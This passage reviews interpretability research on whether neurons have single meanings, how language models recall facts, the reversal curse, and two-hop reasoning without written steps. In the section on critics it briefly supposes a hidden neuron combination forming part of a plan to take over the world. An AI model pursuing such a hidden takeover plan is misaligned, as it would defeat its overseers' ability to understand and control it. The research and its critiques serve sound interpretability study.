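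Cammarata re-examined the neuron in 2026 and concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle share. It also responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables but, according to Hindustan Times, not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature. The revision makes his reinterpretation more modest, because it leaves open whether a neuron with one shape and two typical objects has one meaning or several.

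The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size, on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also reexamined a circuit that he and Chris Olah had published as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should recover it from the combination, but he found none that did.

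Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related meanings as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the meanings were unrelated.

For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. His Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and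 to steam engines.

### Why 1.7% and 70% are not comparable

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning.

The sample is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and the project scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. The 1.7% figure is the share of neurons whose descriptions passed a threshold. The 70% figure is the share judged, with much better AI tools, to have one main meaning. A neuron could easily have one main meaning but a low-scoring description if "ships" described its strongest activations well but its many weak ones badly.

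Comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B is even worse, because the models also differ. The blogger thezvi makes this point but still calls the essay an important update.

### Testing the descriptions

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It found that, in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most of a neuron's influence comes from its few strongest activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss applies here too, although the paper also describes the effect on the model's abilities as modest.

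Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages the neuron would respond to from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description as broad as "American states" would probably be enough to pick out text about Colorado.

A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are better evidence than the audit because a wrong description would fail such tests. They do not rule out exceptions, and according to the paper some neurons are polysemantic.

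*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two inputs that seem unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' outputs, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

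### What the critics dispute

Nanda considers the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a serious problem for the 90% figure, because an inventive enough observer can find something in common between almost any two things. The V-shape account partly avoids this objection, since it also predicts which animals the neuron won't respond to.

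Nanda also worries that explanations of neurons may be incomplete. Even if researchers understand most of what a neuron does, they can't easily rule out another role that it plays only in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Understanding individual neurons doesn't tell researchers what every circuit does, just as understanding the words in a language doesn't tell someone what every sentence means.

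testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but points out that researchers took up this field partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description that works well on ordinary text may not work on the unusual inputs that produce such behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about how far the superposition hypothesis holds. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream also needs compression more, because it carries information between all the layers and has fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary alone. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read MLP neurons directly but would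 still need other tools for the residual stream.

Superposition does not have to be arbitrary. Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that the overlaps between seemingly unrelated features carry over from one language model to another, which would be unlikely if each network had packed its features at random. This supports Cammarata's view that there is usually a reason why meanings share a neuron. But Gong and colleagues describe the associations as not yet fully intelligible, so people may not be able to interpret a pattern even if it is stable across models.

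The practical results so far are mixed too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods, without additional training.

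## How a fact is stored, and why it may not reverse

Researchers have used tools like these to study how a language model recalls a single fact. When a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it may have stored the fact that Apple owns Beats Music, or only the sentence. Either is enough to complete the sentence, but a model that stored the fact should also be able to answer a question that uses different words, starts from Apple, or needs the owner's name for a further step. Models often pass some of these tests and fail others.

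### Tracing one fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced completions like this one through two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Each prompt gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (being owned by), and the next token is the attribute (Apple). In their account, recall has three steps:

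1. In early layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position in the prompt, which here is "by".
3. In later layers, attention brings the attribute from the subject's position to the last position.

The best evidence for this order comes from blocking attention. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. These interventions show that the last position needs information from both the subject and the other words, but they don't identify that information.

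Geva and colleagues read the residual stream with the logit lens. At the end of "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across many subjects, up to about half of the top 50 words, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This is only a correlation, since a model may not use everything the lens finds. Cancelling the output of the early MLPs cut the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. The early MLPs therefore seem to supply these words, although the researchers also measured this effect with the lens, which is only approximate.

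The evidence for the third step also depends partly on the lens. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output to the last position. This fell to 30.2% when the researchers blocked attention to the subject. At the subject's position, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention seems to pick it out from many other associations. In 31.3% of prompts, the answer was the top word in an MLP's output, so attention isn't the only way the model retrieves it.

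MLPs and attention may play different roles in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, but attention matters more in Qwen models. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also suggests that recall is less orderly than a three-step process. Geva and colleagues cite work in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights outside the location that tracing had identified. Tracing can therefore show how information moves during recall without establishing where the model stores it.

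### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models could also go from the attribute back to the subject. They finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. There were 30 facts of each kind, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The largest model then answered new questions in both directions:

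| Order in finetuning | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When the statement was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed 97–100% of the facts, so they could make the inference.

Berglund and colleagues checked whether a score near zero could hide partial learning by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the finetuning data. They found no significant difference. Larger models, a larger dataset and extra facts stated in both orders didn't help. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects an answer, also suggest that examples in the opposite order have little effect on it.

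The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Texts probably state most well-known facts in both orders, which would hide the problem.

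### Why training changes one direction

A very small model shows how this happens. Suppose it can answer only Alice, Bob, Carol or Dan, and has a separate weight for each pair of input name and answer. All the weights start at zero, so every answer has a probability of 25%. We train it on "Alice's husband is Bob":

1. The model takes in the text as far as "is" and gives a probability to each possible next name.
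2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Bob".
3. The gradient is −0.75 for the weight from Alice to Bob, and 0.25 for each of the other weights from Alice.
4. With a learning rate of 1, the weight from Alice to Bob rises to 0.75 and the others from Alice fall to −0.25. The probability of "Bob" after "Alice" rises to 48%.
5. The weights from Bob played no part in the prediction, so their gradient is zero. The probability of "Alice" after "Bob" stays at 25%.

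More training on this sentence brings the first probability close to 100% but leaves the second at 25%. A language model also has to predict "Alice", but from whatever comes before the sentence, not from "Bob".

Real models use the same weights for many facts, so an update could in principle improve the reverse direction too. Berglund and colleagues suggest it would make sense for training to add information about Alice to the model's representation of Bob. But they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts Bob from Alice, not on any later need to predict Alice from Bob.

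*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. After training only in the forward direction, the model gives every possible wife exactly the same score when asked who Bob's wife is.

A statement in the prompt is different because the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its weights. Both names are already in the context, and any later position can use either of them.

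### When stored text becomes usable

Even in the forward direction, a model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They then finetuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

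When each person had one biography, with its sentences always in the same order, the model learned the texts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, it correctly answered 96.6%. Rewording without shuffling gave 41%, and shuffling five times without rewording gave 70%.

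When a model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict a person's employer from the activations near the name only about 2% of the time. The probe succeeded only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned to produce the employer from everything that came before it, including the birth date and university, so a question that gave only the name didn't provide enough of that context. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the probe was nearly 100% accurate from the beginning of the text.

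Probes only show that information is present, but the researchers also controlled the training data, and across their datasets, models that encoded attributes earlier generally answered better. This fits the process Geva and colleagues traced, in which the model gathers attributes at the subject's last token. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography, so the model had probably learned in general to link attributes to names.

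These models were small, and their data were much more regular than internet text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends this kind of dataset by citing evidence that small models trained on it store and use knowledge much as large ones do.

In a second paper under the same title, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested other uses of the stored facts. They ranked 100 university subjects by an invented measure of luck and asked which of two people had studied the luckier one. The model could name people's subjects with 98% accuracy, but after training on 50,000 people, it answered the comparison question correctly only 53.9% of the time, little better than guessing. When it had learned to write down both subjects first, it scored 99.6%.

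Even models trained on varied biographies failed to reverse the facts. Given all the other details about a person, they almost never produced even the first name. They did better only when the training biographies put some of the details before the name. Variety therefore let the models answer many wordings of a question, but only when the question started from the name.

Sometimes a model has stored facts in a usable form but can't retrieve them from an unfamiliar kind of prompt. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model has to work out that the next word should be a country. A small transformer trained on artificial facts of this kind had learned them but scored close to zero on such prompts. After finetuning on half of the subjects, it did well on the other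 half too. The finetuning contained no facts about that other half, so it must have taught the model a new way to retrieve facts it had already stored.

### Learning from a prompt and learning from finetuning

A fair comparison of prompting and finetuning gives the model the same information both ways. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when its prompt contained all of Berglund and colleagues' training statements, but scored close to zero after finetuning on the same statements. The finetuned model always favoured names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description.

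The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". After finetuning on 2,200 short articles about them, the model reversed facts more often than chance. Other statements may have helped it do this indirectly. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can connect eagles with birds without reversing the first statement. Success on this test is therefore weaker evidence of a stored fact than reversing an isolated statement would be.

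The model still did better with the articles in its prompt than after finetuning on them, except when the training data gave only one fact about a category. In that case, both methods did poorly. The researchers then put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model draw inferences from it, and added these to the finetuning data. This closed most of the gap, and finetuning sometimes beat prompting, but it worked by stating conclusions that the original data had left implicit.

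### One fact or two entries?

Many fixes for the reversal curse train the model on the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, with names kept intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that training on both orders nearly removes the gap. It attributes the failure to word order rather than to difficulty with inverse relations such as parent and child.

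Other approaches change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what repairs of this kind do inside a model. In masked training, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The researchers also tried a version for ordinary next-token models, which see a copy of a statement with some words hidden, followed by the full statement. The training data gave most facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one:

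| Dataset | Masked training | Next-token training with a masked copy | Same methods, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that masking helped only if the model sometimes had to predict the first name. For "A is B", this means predicting A from B, which ordinary training leaves out.

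Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP activations from which a model answers the forward and reverse questions. The activations remained far apart, though they might have been unusually similar if both answers came from one stored fact. The researchers also used a linear probe to look for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, and found none. In the next-token model, the difference between a fact and its reverse looked like the difference between two unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two separate entries.

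This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The two questions have different answers, so the activations might differ even if the model used the same stored information for both. The probe would also miss a nonlinear connection. A stronger test would be to edit the forward fact in a repaired model and see whether the reverse answer changes too. Berglund and colleagues cite an editing method that changes only one direction, but that result comes from models without these repairs.

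### A repair without reversed statements

These results might suggest that a model always has to practise going from B to A. Ma and colleagues found a partial exception. They finetuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented married couples, using statements of three kinds:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of these requires the model to produce Alice when given Bob, and only the first contains information about who married whom. Yet the model then correctly answered about half of the questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training on the forward statements alone.

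Their explanation depends on a bias of gradient descent. The four-name model had an independent weight for every pair of names, but a transformer builds such a table by multiplying learned matrices. Ma and colleagues build on an earlier proof by other researchers that, in a one-layer model of this kind, training then tends towards a table with a small nuclear norm. This is a measure of size that is lower when the rows of a table follow the same pattern. For one couple, we can simplify the table to:

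| Input | Weight for answering Alice | Weight for answering Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The forward statement sets the weight from Alice to Bob, and the identity statements set the weights from each name to itself. No training example sets x, the weight from Bob back to Alice. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so the bias towards a small norm favours a connection from Bob to Alice. The word "wife" then makes the model choose Alice over Bob. Without the identity statements, the solution with the smallest norm leaves x at 0.

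This is better evidence of something like a stored fact, because the model could give the reverse answer without being trained on it. But the proof assumes that the model already represents "wife of" as the opposite of "husband of". In the real model, the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, so the researchers had to use the version with Alice's husband. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, but only 10% for names of three tokens. As the researchers increased weight decay, accuracy rose from 12% to 55%, then fell to 33%. Many of the remaining errors came from a shortcut in which the model repeated the name in the question, such as answering "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife.

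### Searching forwards for a backward answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can sometimes answer a reverse question even if it has stored the fact in only one direction. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about them before answering.

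In one question, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled one celebrity after another, such as Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and rejected those whose descriptions didn't match. Each check went from name to description, the order in which the model had learned the fact. But the model had to come up with the right name before it could check it, so the researchers had included training examples in which it produced a random name from the list.

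The reasoning model also did better on a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered, whereas adding inferences to the training data helped only with the facts those inferences were about. It did especially well when it could reach an answer by combining several facts. On strict reversals, which can't be answered that way, it did better than the finetuned model without reasoning, which failed even with 16 attempts. It still did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt, partly because it often made mistakes when checking a name against its own memory.

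## Combining two facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught language models that Russ's spouse is Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. This is a two-hop question because the model has to get from Russ to Hay, then from Hay to Showing. Hay is called the bridge, which the question doesn't name but the model has to find.

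The model uses both facts in the order it learned them, so the reversal curse is no obstacle here. If it can write "Russ is married to Hay" before it answers, it usually gets the city right. Answering without any written steps is much harder.

### Composition, memory or guesswork

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could reach the correct answer, the United States, by finding the year, 1984, and then the host. But it could also get there because her name often appears near "United States" in its training data, or because "United States" is a good guess for many questions whose answer is a country.

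Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in training text, and try to rule out guesses based on how common an answer is. Invented facts give a stricter control, because no web page could have linked Russ to Showing. Balesni and colleagues also compare the model's loss on the right answers with its loss on random answers from other questions. If the two losses are equal, the model has learned nothing about which answer belongs to which question.

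A model may use two methods at once. Balesni and colleagues note that attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed real two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts.

### Finding the bridge in time

Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose a model has stored Russ's marriage in layer 10 and Hay's birthplace in layer 20. It finds Hay at layer 10, and layer 20 can then look up the city. If the facts are stored the other way round, the model finds Hay only at layer 20, past the layer that holds Hay's birthplace. Writing "Hay" down solves this because the next forward pass starts from the first layer.

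If training put each fact in one random layer, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. Layer order alone would then predict about 50% accuracy, or more if models store facts in several places.

Researchers can test this account by changing the bridge inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with the Jacobian lens, which reads words from a model's activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

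They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge with a random alternative from the same category. The top answer changed to the one matching the new bridge in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence of composition, since a model that had only memorised "spins webs" together with "8" should have kept answering 8.

The vector for "spider" might contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers' vectors at various depths. Swapping the bridge took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the bridge before it has worked out the answer. Intermediate results also came before the answer when Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens's top word became 21 first, then 42, and finally 49.

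In the 30% or more of trials where the swap failed, the model may have recalled the answer without using the bridge, or the lens's vector may not have matched the model's own representation. The swaps alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Longer chains fit the account less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded activations from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On average, for Llama 3's four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2, before the first bridge became readable at the subject's name at layer 5.6. They found no reversal on two-hop questions. They suggest that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and later layers select among them. This could help a model guess the end of a chain without following every step. But decoding doesn't show which information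 the model uses, so the result is better evidence against a strict sequence of steps than for any particular alternative.

### A second copy of the facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to study how composition develops. Their eight-layer model learned 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. They used 95% of these facts to build 273,600 two-hop training examples, and the model saw the other 5% only on their own.

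After about 14,000 updates, the model had fitted over 99% of its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the 95%. Its accuracy on these questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training, a delay like the one in the modular addition network. On questions that combined two of the set-aside facts, it still scored zero after 2 million updates.

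Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens to find out why. In the trained model, the lower layers find the bridge, and the layers from 5 upwards look up the second fact. The model therefore needs two copies of many facts, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Nothing in training pushed the model to store the set-aside facts in the upper layers, because they were never needed for a second hop.

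This also suggests why the model eventually stops memorising. Storing every fact and every two-hop answer separately would take 313,600 entries, while two full copies of the facts take at most 80,000. Weight decay favours the smaller solution, and stronger weight decay made the switch happen earlier. A higher ratio of two-hop examples to facts also made it happen earlier, but more data at the same ratio did not.

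A second task supports the explanation. The model had to compare two entities on an attribute such as age. It can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs to store each fact only once. With long training, the model could compare entities using facts it had seen only on their own.

### What pretraining prepares

A pretrained model can often use a newly finetuned fact to answer a two-hop question, without training on any two-hop questions about that fact. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) finetuned OLMo-7b on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model then tended to rank "Japanese" highly as the language of people in John Doe's city.

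Feng and colleagues explain this with what they call extractive structures. Finetuning stores the new fact in some components, and other components already shaped by pretraining find the fact and process it further. In this example, the later components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

If this is right, it should matter where finetuning stores the fact. The researchers kept some layers' weights fixed during finetuning and measured how highly the model ranked the right answer, with 0 as the best possible rank:

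| Layers kept fixed | New fact needed for the first hop | New fact needed for the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Freezing the early layers harmed only questions that needed the new fact first, and freezing the late layers harmed only those that needed it second. In both cases, the model could still recall the fact itself. This is some of the best evidence for the layer-order account, because the researchers controlled where the model could store each fact. It also shows that ordinary finetuning stores a fact in both the early and late layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* similarly finds that models retrieve finetuned facts by two routes, at the tokens of a name and at the end of the prompt.

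Feng and colleagues also propose an explanation for how pretraining creates these structures. If a model has already learned a fact when it is trained on one of the fact's consequences, it can either memorise the consequence or learn to derive it from the fact. It can't learn to derive the consequence if that comes first in training, because it hasn't learned the fact yet.

One experiment tested this hypothesis with made-up rules in which a fact such as "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied a consequence such as "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned the facts before the consequences, or both mixed together, could apply the rule to new people. Models that learned the consequences first did much worse, although they had learned the same statements. They still improved slightly on the new people, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

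In another test, the researchers took the weight changes from learning the consequences and added them to a model that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the consequences that followed from those different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13, so the weight changes must have contained something like a general rule. But the model also ranked some of the original consequences higher than before, so the weight changes also contained some memorised answers.

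### Practice in the second position

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) extended Wang and colleagues' experiment to questions that mixed set-aside facts with facts from the two-hop training examples. They describe three stages. The model first memorised its training data. It then answered new questions that combined facts from the two-hop examples. Much later, it could also use a set-aside fact for the first hop, but never for the second.

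To test what practice the model needs for the second hop, the researchers stopped using certain facts as second hops in the training examples. The model then failed on questions that required those facts as the second hop, though it could still use them as the first. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable earlier.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a readable bridge is enough for a model to combine two facts. During the memorising stage, the logit lens could already identify the bridge in 92.1% of cases, although the model could not yet answer new two-hop questions. Whether the model represented the same bridge similarly across different questions predicted success better. A researcher who checks only whether the bridge is readable could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is combining the facts.

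Models trained on ordinary sentences show a similar pattern. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of direct questions about people who appeared only in plain biographies, but did no better than chance, at about 1%, on questions such as when someone's closest friend was born.

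For another group of people, the researchers added training text that combined facts in this way. The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy for this group to 76% but left it at about 1% for everyone else. Text that left out the friend's name helped by itself, perhaps because it resembled the test questions, but text that always named the friend did not.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see a person in combined contexts before it can reason about them in this way. However, some of the 76% could reflect memorised answers, because the added text may have contained them. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1%, which also suggests that the models had not learned a general way to combine facts.

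### When new facts fail to combine

Balesni and colleagues tested larger models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. They finetuned them on 693 invented chains like the one from Russ to Showing, with each question in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included two-hop questions, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test questions were about the other 243.

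All four models learned the individual facts. They did well when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could measure loss for two of the models, and it was almost the same on right answers as on random ones.

The researchers then tried to make the model store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only layers 0–12 of Llama 3 on the first facts, only layers 12–24 on the second facts, and all layers on the two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge in a middle layer. This worked on the training questions but not on new ones. So storing the facts in the right order may be necessary for answering two-hop questions, but it isn't enough.

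Llama 3 did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, where it could have learned to connect Russ directly with Showing because the two names appeared close together. It also did better than chance when both facts were in the prompt, where it didn't need to retrieve either fact from its weights.

The clearest success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to give an attribute of that language, such as its creator or release year. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled over 99% of the new facts and knew about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately. That is well above chance, and no document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator. But the model failed on most questions for which it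 knew both facts.

### Two and three steps in recent models

Larger models do much better when both facts come from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Guessing at random among the 118 known elements would be right less than 1% of the time, and few web pages are likely to connect Tesla's age with the periodic table.

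| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Both models date from 2025. Capability at this task doesn't rise with every release, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

Greenblatt's questions use real facts, so nobody can check how often those facts appeared together during training. The scores are still hard to explain by guessing or memorised pairs alone, especially on three-hop questions. They also show that the failures seen in small models and with newly finetuned facts don't reflect a general limit on what a model can do in one forward pass.

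### Why natural and new facts differ

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the model represents the bridge. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning Hay's birthplace trains it to look up a fact with "Hay" as an input. To answer a two-hop question, it has to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and ordinary training on separate facts doesn't push the two representations to match.

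Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a mismatch of this kind in small transformers. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. So the upper layers don't learn to look up a fact from a bridge that the lower layers have just found.

When the researchers trained the upper layers to do this, using single facts in the form of internal activations, accuracy rose substantially on the questions that had failed. They also tried a looped model, which passes its activations through the same four layers twice. In the table, a fact counts as practised if it appeared in two-hop training examples:

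| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | Succeeds late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84% |

Looping also made the bridge's internal representation much more like its representation as an input. The cosine similarity between the two rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 0 means the vectors are unrelated and 1 means they point the same way. On sentences based on real facts, the looped models scored 62% to 79% when the second fact was not practised.

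However, looping both encourages the model to represent the bridge consistently and gives it another pass through its lower layers, where it can use the facts stored there. The experiment therefore supports both the layer-order account and the idea of a mismatch, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

The explanation that best fits both natural and new facts is probably that the model needs a familiar bridge. Scala, Tokyo and London each appear in many pretraining documents, as the answer to some questions and the starting point of others. Pretraining would therefore have taught the model to represent each of them consistently, and trained its later layers to use that representation. When the model learns a new fact that leads to Scala, it can combine that fact with what it has already learned about Scala. Hay appeared in only two facts, and the model was never trained to get from one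 to the other.

This would also explain a result that doesn't fit a simple rule about practice. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, OLMo could use a new fact about who was mayor of London as a second hop without any practice on that fact in that position, but its training had included London in many other contexts. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since ranking the right answer highly is easier than producing it.

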